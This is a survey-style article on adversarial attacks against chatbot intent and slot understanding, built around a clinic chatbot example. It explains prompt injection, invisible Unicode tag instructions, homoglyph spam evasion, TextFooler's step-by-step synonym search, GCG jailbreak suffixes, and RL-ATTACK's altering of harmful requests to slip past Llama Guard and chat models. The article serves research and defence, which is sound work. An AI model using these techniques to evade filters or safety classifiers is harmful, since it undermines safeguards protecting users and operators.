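# Adversarial attacks on the language understanding of chatbots and voice assistants

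## What is a chatbot's understanding layer, and what counts as an attack on it?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person in ordinary language, typed or spoken. Chatbots include voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, help windows on company websites, and general assistants such as ChatGPT. People can phrase the same request in many ways, but the software can carry out only the operations its developers gave it. The understanding layer is the part of the program that turns each message into a meaning the rest can act on. In older chatbots, it consists of several classifiers, small programs that each sort an input into one of a few categories. In newer ones, this job and most of the others are done by a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

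Attackers target the understanding layer because every later step relies on its output. For example, a clinic's chatbot might book appointments, cancel them and read out test results. If it mistakes a question for a cancellation, a patient loses a place in the queue. If someone tricks it into reading out another person's results, the clinic has a data breach. Both can happen without anyone breaking into the clinic's servers.

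### A message's path through a classical chatbot

Suppose a patient says to this chatbot, "Cancel my appointment with Dr Shah on Tuesday morning." Speech recognition turns the sound into text (a typed message skips this step). The text then passes through a fixed series of components for language understanding, dialogue state tracking, choosing an action, wording a reply and, in a voice system, speech synthesis. In *Dialogue Systems Engineering*, Nakano, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025) call this the pipeline architecture and note that toolkits such as Rasa still use variants of it.

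According to *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the language-understanding component extracts three things from each message. The domain is the broad subject, here appointments rather than test results. The intent is the task the message asks for, here cancelling an appointment. The slots are the details the task needs, and the patient has supplied three: the doctor (Dr Shah), the date (Tuesday) and the time of day (morning).

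The simplest systems find the domain, intent and slots with handwritten patterns, which are in effect lists of accepted phrases. Most systems instead learn from sentences that annotators have labelled with all three. The model learns to tag each word of a new sentence as the beginning of a slot value, the continuation of one, or neither. An extra tag at the end of the sentence gives the domain and intent together. A dictionary then converts the words into forms the database accepts, so that "Dr Shah" becomes a staff number and "Tuesday" a calendar date.

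When these decisions are made one after another, an early mistake causes later ones. Uprety and Jeong (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Multi Domain Dialog System*, describe the usual order at the time as domain first, then intent and slots within that domain. A clinic chatbot that files the cancellation under test results will never look for an appointment date. To avoid this, they used one network to make all three decisions at once, though all three then depend on the same reading of the sentence.

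The next part is the dialogue state, the chatbot's running record of what the user wants. If Dr Shah has two appointments with this patient on Tuesday morning and the patient answers a follow-up question with "the early one", the chatbot needs that record to interpret the reply. A wrong value stays in the record until somebody corrects it, and corrections are harder for speech systems to recognise than ordinary sentences. Jurafsky and Martin attribute this to frustrated users, who speak louder, longer and with exaggerated pitch.

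The chatbot then chooses what to do. Early commercial systems asked questions until every slot had a value, queried the database and reported the result using a template. A more careful system also compares the speech recogniser's confidence score with three thresholds. If the score is below the lowest threshold, the system rejects the message and says it did not understand. Between the lowest and the middle, it asks the user whether it has understood correctly. Between the middle and the highest, it repeats its understanding in passing ("And what time on Tuesday?"). Above the highest, it goes ahead without confirming.

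This is a sensible guard against accidents, since a garbled recording will often produce a low score. It is weaker against an attacker because, as Uprety and Jeong note from earlier work, small deliberate changes to an input can lead a neural network to a wrong decision with high confidence. The system then skips the confirmation question.

### One model in place of several components

The idea of giving each task a fixed set of slots to fill dates to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program. According to Jurafsky and Martin, systems built on that idea dominated industry for more than thirty years. Researchers began merging the separate components of the pipeline in the late 2010s. According to *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025), models that learned the whole path from conversation history to reply could match or beat pipelines on some benchmarks, and large pre-trained language models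 then made the fully merged design practical. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes this design as a single neural model that handles understanding, state tracking, choice of action and wording.

The old steps remain in a different form. A language model in the clinic's chatbot receives the conversation so far and produces either a reply or a request to run a tool, which is a program the developer has made available to it. To cancel the appointment, the model names the cancellation tool and supplies the doctor and date. The choice of tool takes the place of the intent, the values passed to the tool take the place of the slots, and the conversation serves as the dialogue state.

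Such a model receives text from several sources, so developers label each piece with a message role that marks where it came from. The roles are system, user, assistant (the model's own earlier replies) and tool (the output of a program). The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, for instance that the clinic's chatbot may disclose results only to the patient who has logged in. Vendors define these roles differently. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, "system" messages come only from OpenAI, and the clinic's instructions would carry a separate "developer" role.

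When instructions conflict, the role of each message's source determines which take priority. OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules first, then system, developer and user messages, with overridable guidelines below them. Tool outputs, the model's earlier replies and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. OpenAI's later explainer, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, places this chain of command at the core of the Model Spec.

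The application sets the role labels, so a user cannot simply claim to be the developer. But OpenAI's models learn to respect the ranking through training, and the *Model Spec* acknowledges that production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The models are therefore not guaranteed to follow the ranking, which leaves room for prompt injection, text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's.

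All of this text shares the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as everything the model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. The system prompt, every message, tool results, attached documents and tool descriptions all count towards the window's limit, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Several of Anthropic's models accept a million tokens, but Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills. OpenAI cuts down very long ChatGPT conversations, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain. A detail that a patient gave early on could therefore drop out of the dialogue state without any error message.

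The largest change for security is in what passes through the understanding layer. In a classical chatbot, only the user's message does, and the program inserts database records into a template without interpreting them. In a chatbot built on a language model, the free-text note on an appointment record comes back as a tool message, and the model that interprets the patient's request also interprets the note. Anyone who can write in that field can therefore supply text to the understanding layer.

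### Where the layer sits in the whole system

Ye and Li divide a chatbot into four modules in *Chatbot Security and Privacy in the Age of Personal Assistants*. Their newest references date from 2020, so the scheme predates today's language-model chatbots, but it is still a useful way to describe a chatbot's parts.

| Module | What it does | In the clinic's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Takes the user's input, checks identity, recognises speech | The phone app and its login |
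| Communication | Carries messages between the modules, encrypts them and watches traffic | The connection to the clinic's server |
| Response generation | Interprets the message and produces a reply | The classifiers or the language model |
| Database | Stores history, preferences and other data | Appointments and test results |

The understanding layer belongs to response generation, except for speech recognition, which Ye and Li place in the client module. In a voice assistant, an attacker can target either part.

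The map also shows which attacks fall outside the subject. Ye and Li report that an eavesdropper can guess which command someone gave to Alexa from the size of the encrypted packets. This is a privacy attack and doesn't affect how Alexa interprets the message. SQL injection, in which an attacker hides a database command inside ordinary input, is harder to classify. If the clinic's code pastes a slot value straight into a database query, the malicious text passes through the understanding layer, but that layer extracts the value correctly. The fault is in the code, which doesn't check the value before putting it in the query.

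These borders are less clear with a language model, because it may write the database request itself and then interpret the result. An attack on interpretation can then cause damage that belongs in the database category of Ye and Li's scheme.

### Adversarial examples and ordinary noise

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers showed in 2013 that slightly altered inputs could make neural networks fail. TextAttack is an open-source library for generating such attacks, and its documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives the example of a picture of a pig that a classifier mistakes for an airliner after a change no person can see.

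Text offers no exact equivalent, because any change to a sentence is visible. Researchers have settled for two kinds of similarity. An altered message may look almost the same as the original, with a few characters changed like typing errors, or it may be a paraphrase that means the same. TextAttack mentions the concern that a spellchecker can undo much of the first kind. A paraphrase has no misspellings to correct. It counts as an attack if, for example, a receptionist would read it as a cancellation but the clinic's classifier labels it a booking. Attackers can find such wordings by automated search.

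Language models face the same problem. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could still recognise a maths problem after another model had rewritten it to resemble a coding task. The rewrites came in three strengths: a change of vocabulary, structure, or genre. A human reader could still see the maths in all of them. GPT-5, no longer OpenAI's newest model, reached 64% accuracy on problems written as bug reports, and the paper leaves a lightweight classifier with comparable robustness to future work. It attributes trained classifiers' errors to coding words, which pull the message towards the coding category.

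Ordinary noise can cause the same errors as an attack without anyone intending them. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) classes background noise, echo, accent and speaking rate under environmental robustness, and deliberately constructed changes, malicious inputs and manipulation of the training process under adversarial robustness. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction for text, between manipulated prompts and situations the developers did not expect.

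Accidental noise and attacks differ in how the input came about, so the same misspelling could be either. A clinic that tests its chatbot on a thousand typical typing errors learns how often such accidents make it fail. But an attacker needs only one error that works and can reuse it indefinitely, so a good score on noise is weak evidence that the chatbot can resist attacks.

Prompt injection does not fit the definition of an adversarial example very well, because the model often interprets the injected instruction as a person would. The model's mistake is that it follows an instruction from the wrong author. Prompt injection is still an attack on the understanding layer, because identifying which text counts as an instruction is part of working out what a message means.

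### Who attacks, with what knowledge, and from where

The US government's standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on machine learning systems by when they occur in the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Three of these distinctions are enough to classify attacks on chatbots.

The first is the attacker's goal. NIST groups attacks on predictive systems such as classifiers into evasion (causing errors while the system is in use), poisoning (corrupting training data) and privacy attacks, and adds misuse for systems that generate text. In the clinic, an attacker might want to cancel a stranger's appointment, obtain test results, make the service unusable or get the chatbot to write something its provider forbids. Security engineers often sort such threats with STRIDE, a threat model with six categories, from spoofing to elevation of privilege. A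 precise goal is harder to reach than a vague one, because a thief of medical data needs one particular misreading, while any misreading will do for someone who wants to annoy the clinic.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can use them to calculate which change to the input will do the most harm. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Vassilev, in a NIST presentation, adds a gray-box category between them. Keeping the model secret blocks white-box attacks, but Ye and Li call reliance on secrecy bad practice because black-box attacks still work. Secrecy is also not always possible. If the clinic builds on a model that anyone can download, attackers can download it too and develop their attacks on their own copy.

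Attackers also differ in their point of access. A user attacks through the conversation itself. Others may never talk to the chatbot, but write content that it will later read, such as a referral letter, a web page or the note on an appointment. In Vassilev's diagram of a company chatbot, the model draws on documents, databases and the web, and can trigger other programs and generate email. A supplier of training data or of a ready-made model has the earliest access, before the clinic's chatbot has served any patients.

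These distinctions can be combined in any way, and they change what an experimental result means. A white-box attack that works nearly every time may be weak evidence of what an anonymous user could do through a chat window, so a modest black-box result against a live service can be more alarming.

### Measuring an attack

Two numbers recur in the experiments. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the system still gets right when someone is attacking it. For a classifier, where an attack aims to overturn a correct answer, they are related by simple arithmetic:

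accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Suppose the clinic's intent classifier labels 95 of 100 messages correctly, and an attacker can make it mislabel 60% of those 95. That is 57 messages, which leaves 38 labeled correctly and lowers the classifier's accuracy from 95% to 38%.

TextAttack reports an attack on an older type of neural network that judged whether film reviews were positive. The network got 157 of 200 reviews right (78.5%). Typo-like changes overturned 128 of those 157 answers, a success rate of 81.5%, leaving 29 of the 200 correct (14.5%). The successful attacks changed 15.5% of the words on average, or roughly three words in a review of about 19. Each needed about 33 queries, few enough that they would probably go undetected on an unprotected chatbot.

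Attack success rates from two papers may not be comparable, because the papers may use different denominators. TextAttack leaves out inputs that the model already got wrong, since there is no correct answer to overturn. If it had divided by all 200 reviews, the same attack's success rate would have been 64%.

Accuracy under attack is harder to define when a chatbot writes free text and no single answer is correct. The attack success rate still applies, but it depends on what a study counts as success and how many tries it allows. An attack that works 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

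Even for a classifier, a small measured error can be a complete failure for the patient. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish the slot error rate, the proportion of slots with wrong values, from task success, which measures whether the system did the right thing. If an attacker changes only the date in the request to cancel Dr Shah's appointment, two of the three slots are still correct, but the clinic cancels the wrong appointment.

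## How do attackers find wording that a chatbot misreads?

Suppose an attacker wants the clinic's intent classifier to mislabel a cancellation that any receptionist would understand. Finding the right wording is a search problem, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, state formally. A classifier f gives a message x its correct label y. The attacker looks for an altered message x′ that satisfies two conditions:

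f(x′) ≠ y  and  sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

Here sim scores the similarity of the two messages from 0 to 1, and ε is the lowest score the attacker will accept. Any wrong label satisfies the first condition. An attacker who needs one particular label t, such as "booking", replaces that condition with f(x′) = t.

TextAttack builds every attack from four interchangeable parts. A transformation produces candidate messages, and a search method decides which ones to try. A goal function checks whether the model misreads a candidate, and constraints check whether the new wording is acceptable, for example whether it keeps the original meaning. Most of the experiments below used these parts against classifiers of film reviews or spam. An intent classifier is also a text classifier, so the same methods apply, but the success rates may differ.

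### Why words are harder to search than pixels

An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel in an image. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker with white-box access can calculate the model's gradient, which shows for each pixel whether making it slightly brighter or darker would increase the model's error. Thousands of changes too small to see can then add up to a wrong answer. In text, no word lies one per cent of the way from "cancel" to "book", so the attacker has to switch from one word to another.

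The number of possible rewordings grows quickly with the number of words an attacker can replace. "Please cancel my appointment with Dr Shah on Tuesday" has six words besides "my", "with" and "on". If each of the six had 50 possible replacements, the message would have 51⁶ versions (counting the original words), or more than 17 billion. Most would be useless to the attacker, because a single swap can change the request. For example, "Thursday" is close to "Tuesday" in spelling and in use, but a patient who writes it is asking to cancel a different appointment.

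### Changing characters

The simplest alterations are misspellings. An attacker can delete, insert or swap letters, put a space inside a word, or replace the letter o with a zero. An attacker can also make changes that nobody can see by using Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character. For example, the Cyrillic alphabet has a letter that looks just like a Latin "a" but has a different number, and a zero-width space has a number but no visible form.

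These characters interfere with tokenisation, the step that cuts a text into tokens from the model's vocabulary. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains that the inserted characters lie outside that vocabulary, so the model receives wrong word pieces or a marker for an unknown word. If an attacker replaces one letter of "cancel" with its Cyrillic double, the classifier gets fragments of a word that still looks normal to the receptionist. An attacker can decide where to put such characters by using an evolutionary search, which generates many edited messages, keeps those that most reduce the correct label's score, and varies them again.

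Criminals used invisible characters before machine-learning researchers studied them. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), the security company Avanan discovered in late 2018 that phishers were hiding zero-width characters in malicious links to get past Microsoft Office 365's filters.

Invisible characters and look-alike letters still get spam past some text-message filters. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, sent altered spam from a new SIM card to three phone apps that filter messages by their content. The best app, Mezo, caught 89.6% of the unaltered spam, 42.6% of the spam with invisible characters and 41.2% of the spam with look-alikes. The other two apps caught about 79% of the unaltered spam, and these changes cut that to between 40% and 46%. Even a visible space inside spam keywords cut Mezo's accuracy to 47.3%.

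Salman and colleagues also found that invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact when sent to an Android phone and an iPhone. Control characters that reverse the displayed order of text did not, although they had fooled classifiers in offline tests.

Better training data solves only part of the problem. Salman and colleagues trained their own spam classifier on BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for classification. The classifier caught 99.0% of unaltered spam and 94.1% of spam with added spaces, but only 41.3% of spam with look-alike characters.

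Large language models can also read characters that are invisible to people. Unicode contains a disused set of invisible "tags" that mirror the ordinary keyboard characters. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) reports that several leading models process these tags as normal text and follow instructions written in them, which is a form of prompt injection.

### Replacing words one at a time

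A filter for strange characters can't catch an attack made of correctly spelled words. TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, replaces words with synonyms. It is a black-box attack, but it needs to see the classifier's confidence in each label as well as the label itself. It works in four steps:

1. Remove each word in turn and record how much confidence the classifier loses in the correct label. Rank the words by this loss and skip common function words such as "the".
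2. Take the highest-ranked word and collect up to 50 synonyms. TextFooler represents words as lists of numbers, accepts only pairs whose similarity is above 0.7, and discards synonyms that are a different part of speech.
3. Put each synonym into the message. If the whole sentence remains similar enough to the original, send it to the classifier.
4. If any synonym changes the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the synonym that lowers the confidence most and move on to the next word.

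The importance score in the first step is

I(w) = f_y(x) − f_y(x without w)

where f_y is the classifier's confidence in the correct label. If removing the word is enough to change the label, TextFooler adds the new label's gain in confidence to the score.

The table below applies the method to the clinic's message. The confidences are invented for illustration.

| Message sent to the classifier | Confidence in "cancel" | Label |
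|---|---|---|
| Original message | 0.92 | Cancel |
| Without "cancel" | 0.30 | Book |
| Without "appointment" | 0.74 | Cancel |
| Without "Tuesday" | 0.90 | Cancel |
| "scrap" for "cancel" | 0.84 | Cancel |
| "withdraw" for "cancel" | 0.79 | Cancel |
| "drop" for "cancel" | 0.66 | Cancel |
| "drop", and "visit" for "appointment" | 0.59 | Cancel |
| "drop", and "booking" for "appointment" | 0.38 | Book |

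Removing "cancel" lowers the chatbot's confidence in the correct label by 0.62 and changes the label. If its confidence in "book" rises from 0.05 to 0.60 at the same time, the word's score is 0.62 + 0.55 = 1.17. "Appointment" scores 0.18 and "Tuesday" 0.02, so the attack starts with "cancel". No synonym for it changes the label, but "drop" lowers confidence the most, so the attack keeps it. The attack then replaces "appointment" with "booking", which changes the label. The result is "Please drop my booking with Dr Shah on Tuesday", which a receptionist would treat as a cancellation. The search takes 15 queries, one for the original message, nine for versions with a word removed and five for versions with a word replaced.

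This kind of search is called greedy because it never reverses a choice. Jin and colleagues used it to attack a BERT classifier of short film reviews and reduced its accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack took an average of 166 queries per review and changed about a sixth of the words. When the researchers picked the words at random instead of ranking them, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Much of the attack's effect therefore comes from finding the few words the classifier relies on.

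Hiding a model's confidence scores slows the search but doesn't prevent it. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists four attacks that use only the predicted label. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, each attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 1.3%, using 1,000 queries per example. TextFooler, which uses confidence scores, reduced it to 4.0% with 60 queries per example.

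BERT-Attack follows the same general plan but gets its replacements from BERT, which predicts words that would fit a gap in a sentence. These replacements suit the context better than entries from a list of synonyms. But a word that fits can still change the meaning. For example, "cancel" and "book" both fit in "Please ___ my appointment".

An attacker who practises on a private copy of one model can't count on the resulting examples working against a different model. When Jin and colleagues tried their altered film reviews on models they had not attacked, those models still classified between 75% and 90% of them correctly. On the sentence-pair task, the range was 49% to 68%.

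### Gradients and universal triggers

White-box access makes much of this trial and error unnecessary. HotFlip, an attack from 2018, uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible character swap would increase the model's error. One calculation can compare many swaps that a black-box attacker would have to test with separate queries. The estimate is rough because a gradient is only reliable for small changes to the input, and a character swap is a large one. HotFlip is now mainly of historical interest, and Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, left it out of a comparison of attacks because it did not work with recent BERT-based models.

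HotFlip and TextFooler need a new search for every message. A universal trigger is a short sequence of words that causes errors when added to almost any message. Finding one means searching over many messages at once, which may take a lot of computation, but anyone can then reuse the result. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a later white-box attack, applied the idea to large language models and produced an ending that, when added to harmful requests, makes the models more likely to comply. Such phrases often look like gibberish, and Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Insight to Exploit* that this makes them detectable by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model.

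### Language models that write the attack

An attacker can also reword the whole sentence. Early paraphrase attacks used translation systems or fixed rewriting rules, and Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) review them in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Large language models can now rewrite the sentence and revise it after each failed attempt.

The main attack by Sultana and colleagues, Dynamic Deceptor, gives several roles to one language model. The model first explains why the target classified a text as, say, spam. It then turns that explanation into instructions for rewriting the text, follows them, and scores the similarity of the old and new texts from 1 to 10. If the target still classifies the text correctly or the similarity is too low, the process repeats, for up to eight rounds. The attacker needs to see only the label the target assigns, and each text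 costs about seven US cents with GPT-4o.

Sultana and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both released in 2024, which classified texts from instructions alone. They used only texts that the target model had classified correctly before the attack. In the last column of the table, GPT-4o wrote the attacks and Llama-3-70B was the target, which resembles a case where the attacker doesn't know which model a company uses.

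| Text to disguise | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o against Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 63.5% | 53.1% |
| Spam, second dataset | 47.4% | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 98.9% | 93.1% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 86.0% | 53.0% |
| False political claims | 65.5% | 100% | 60.9% |

An earlier method, PromptAttack, had a language model add typos, synonyms and paraphrases without guidance from the target models' own explanations. It succeeded at most 1.15% of the time on the same targets, far less often than rewriting guided by those explanations.

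Sultana and colleagues then tried the successful texts on other published classifiers, where 68% to 100% of them also worked. These rates cover only texts that had already fooled one model, so they overstate the chance that a new text will succeed. Of the spam messages rewritten with GPT-4o, 51.5% fooled GPT-4o and 86.3% of those also fooled the other classifier, so about 44% of the rewritten messages fooled both.

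A more serious problem with the results for hate speech and toxic comments is that the rewritten texts were often less aggressive than the originals, as Sultana and colleagues acknowledge. In one example, the model was instructed to make a hateful tweet respectful. If the new tweet is harmless, any classifier that accepts it is right, but the success rate and the transfer rate both count that correct answer as an error. The results for political claims have a similar problem. One false statement held a congressman responsible for a loan guarantee, and the rewritten version said that he had supported it, which is a different claim.

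The spam results are more convincing, because a reworded advertisement can still work as an advertisement. But they are among the lowest in the table, and the model often left out phone numbers and links, which a spammer would have to put back.

RL-ATTACK, Chen and colleagues' method, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The attacker is a BERT model that proposes replacement tokens. During training, it changes tokens at random positions and receives a reward equal to the drop in the target's confidence in the correct label. To attack a new text, it ranks the tokens by influence, much as TextFooler does, and tries up to 40 learned replacements for each of the top three.

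Chen and colleagues tested the trained attacker on BERT classifiers that predict whether one sentence follows from another. On the first of three test sets, it reduced accuracy to 2.0%, using an average of 13 queries per example. On the other two, it reduced accuracy to below 1%, compared with 8% to 10% for TextFooler. Training accounts for only a small part of the drop in accuracy, because the untrained attacker reduced accuracy to between 2% and 6%.

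The design also allows for a reward for keeping the meaning:

total reward = α × loss of confidence + (1 − α) × similarity

But Chen and colleagues set α to 1 in their final version, so the attacker gets no reward for similarity. They found no setting that was consistently better, and relied on the limit of three changed tokens to keep the text close to the original. Changing three tokens can easily change the correct answer in this task. Jin and colleagues give the example of replacing "kid" with "girl". A sentence about a running kid does not establish that a girl is running, so a classifier is right to change its answer after this replacement.

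Chen and colleagues also trained the attacker on Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, and then used it to alter harmful requests to chat models. This tests whether changes learned on a practice target also work on the real one. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, gave safe replies to only 11.5% of the altered requests according to one automatic judge, and to 42.0% according to another. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 92.6% and 84.0%. When the untrained attacker altered the requests, the second judge rated 84.4% of GPT-5.4-mini's replies safe, almost the same share, so there is little sign that the training transferred. Chen and colleagues did not try GPT-5, Claude or Gemini Pro because they expected the providers to ban their accounts.

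### Do the altered messages keep their meaning?

All these success rates depend on the assumption that the original label is still correct for the altered text. Attack programs check this with similarity scores from models that also make mistakes. Sultana and colleagues compared a sentence calling a project a complete success with one calling it a complete failure. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses for this check, gave the pair a similarity of 0.82, but gave only 0.29 to a spam message and a rewritten version that served the same purpose.

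People are better judges, but their answers depend on what they are asked. Jin and colleagues had two people assess each of 100 altered film reviews. The labels people gave the altered and original versions agreed 92% of the time, and they rated the similarity at 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues objected that two sentences can seem similar because most of their words are the same. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of GeneticAttack, another synonym attack, averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues had proposed.

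Some rewordings absurdly change the meaning of the text. TextFooler replaced a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" with a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's output changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack.

Morris and colleagues proposed four kinds of constraint, which an attack may need in different combinations. The altered text should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, and not look suspicious to a reader. They then built a stricter version of TextFooler that used a grammar checker and raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, thresholds chosen with the help of human ratings. The average rating for preserved meaning rose to about 4, and the success rate across five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

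This is strong evidence that most of TextFooler's success came from loose constraints. A far more thorough search under the same strict rules used more than 160 times as many queries but raised success on film reviews only from 10.6% to 12.0%, so success was low because valid examples made from synonyms were rare, not because the search method was weak.

Dyrmishi and colleagues later ran a larger test, with 378 participants and nine word-level attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews. Participants correctly labeled 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the altered ones, though the results varied widely by attack. They correctly labeled 71.1% of the texts altered by BERT-Attack, but only 55.4% for two other attacks that also take their replacements from a language model, little better than guessing between positive and negative. The figure for TextFooler was 85.9%, which was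 not significantly different from the originals.

The good result for TextFooler is consistent with the low ratings that Morris and colleagues found, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably negative. A chatbot needs the details of a request as well as its general meaning, and a reworded request may keep its intent but lose a detail that fills a slot.

Participants also identified 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer. This matters for spam or fake news, which has to convince a human reader, but much less for a message that only a chatbot will see. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about illegally shared PDFs, whose readers know that someone has altered the file and don't mind.

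Attackers can also find valid wordings without an algorithm. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked people to fool a classifier by swapping words while keeping the meaning. The participants often succeeded, and their texts were about as natural as those of the best algorithms and took far less computation. A follow-up, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), found that people chose more common words than the automated attacks did, and replacements closer in meaning than those of most algorithms. Limiting the number of queries would therefore hinder an automated search much more than a patient person with a good vocabulary.

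## How much do reworded messages harm intent recognition and dialogue tracking?

A chatbot has to get several things right in every message, whereas a film-review classifier produces only one label. The harm from a mistake depends on which of those things the chatbot gets wrong. In the earlier clinic example, the patient wants to cancel Tuesday morning's appointment with Dr Shah.

If the wording causes an error in the intent, the chatbot starts the wrong action. It might book a second appointment instead of cancelling the first. If the error is in a slot, the chatbot chooses the right action but gets a detail wrong, such as cancelling Thursday's appointment instead of the one the patient meant. This error is harder to notice, because "Your appointment is cancelled" is the reply the patient expected.

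An error in the dialogue state can affect the chatbot's answers to later messages. Suppose the chatbot has recorded Dr Shaw instead of Dr Shah. When the patient asks "When is she next free?", the chatbot searches Dr Shaw's calendar and offers one of her times. The answer is wrong even though neither the second message nor the chatbot's interpretation of it contains an error.

Researchers use a different score for each kind of error. Intent accuracy is the share of messages given the right intent. Slot F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a system misses slots or reports false ones. Whole-request accuracy is the share of messages in which the intent and every slot are right. The usual score for the dialogue state is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which every recorded value is right.

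The last two scores are the strictest because one mistake is enough to fail. The cancellation requires four decisions: the intent and three slots. If a chatbot makes each one correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets the whole request right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). At 85% per decision, this falls to about 52%.

### Ordinary variation in wording

People phrase requests in unexpected ways without meaning harm, and the resulting loss of accuracy is the baseline for judging an attack. *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021) measured this loss for seven kinds of variation that are common in messages to live chatbots. Their model used BERT to predict the intent and slots together. They tested it on ATIS, which contains questions about flights, and SNIPS, which contains commands such as playing a song. A program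 inserted the misspellings and capital letters, and trained annotators wrote the other variations. The annotators could change only the words around the slot values, so in the clinic's message they could have changed "cancel" but not "Tuesday".

On average, the variations reduced intent accuracy by 13.5% and slot F1 by 18.9 points across both collections. The reductions varied widely, as the results for ATIS show.

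| Variation (ATIS) | Intent accuracy | Slot F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 94.5 |
| All capitals | 72.2% | 22.7 |
| Synonyms | 76.8% | 91.0 |
| Paraphrases | 77.8% | 89.8 |
| Abbreviations | 85.5% | 78.0 |
| Misspellings | 97.4% | 86.5 |
| Other forms of the same word | 97.4% | 94.7 |
| Added punctuation | 98.9% | 87.8 |

Synonyms lowered the model's intent accuracy by 21 points but hardly affected its slot scores, while misspellings lowered the slot scores and hardly affected intent accuracy. The slot scores for synonyms and paraphrases are probably too high, since the annotators had to leave the slot values unchanged. Several of the altered test sets contain only 100 to 250 messages, so differences of a point or two mean little.

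Typing in all capitals harmed the model's slot filling more than any other variation, even though nobody was trying to fool the model. This result covers all 893 test messages. The training messages were mostly in lower case, and this version of BERT treats capital and small letters as different characters.

*NATURE* (Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) tested how a BERT-based model and an older recurrent network handle habits of speech. It made one change to each message, adding a filler phrase, swapping in a synonym or replacing a word with one that sounds similar. The messages came from ATIS, SNIPS and NLU-ED, a crowdsourced collection with 69 intents.

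The study reports a fall in accuracy of up to 40%, but this refers to whole-request accuracy. When a phrase such as "if you can" was added to the end of each message, the BERT-based model still usually recognised the type of request but often got the details wrong. Its average whole-request accuracy fell from 80.6% to 40.3%, while its intent accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 90.7%. On SNIPS, whole-request accuracy fell from 87.9% to 13.1%, while intent accuracy stayed at 97.7%.

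Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues suspect that the models rely on the position of words in a sentence. If most requests in the training data end with a slot value, a model may treat the last words of any message as part of one. The clinic's chatbot might then record the time of day as "morning if you can". No such time exists in the database, so the chatbot would probably ask again and the error would do no harm. Whole-request accuracy counts this error the same as a cancellation on the wrong day.

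The results for synonyms are less reliable than those for fillers because the replacements came from BERT, as in BERT-Attack, and its suggestions for "buy" included "sell". Fourteen researchers checked a sample of messages with all kinds of changes and found the original intent label reasonable for 86% to 89% of the altered messages, compared with about 97.5% of unaltered ones. Some of the models' apparent errors were therefore correct interpretations of a changed request.

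*NATURE* also compares random changes to messages with selected ones, drawing both from the same set of possible changes. When the researchers picked each change at random, the BERT-based model got 59.0% of whole requests right. They then used a different BERT model to pick, for each message, the change that most reduced its confidence in the right answer. This cut the first model's whole-request accuracy to 28.9%, about half the score with random changes.

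### Messages in two languages

Many bilingual people mix languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. A German speaker might ask an English clinic to cancel "my Termin on Dienstag". In *Call Larisa Ivanovna*, Birshert and Artemova (2021) tested how well multilingual models handle such sentences. They knew of no large collection of real code-switched requests to a chatbot, so they made their own from MultiATIS++, a version of the flight questions in seven languages.

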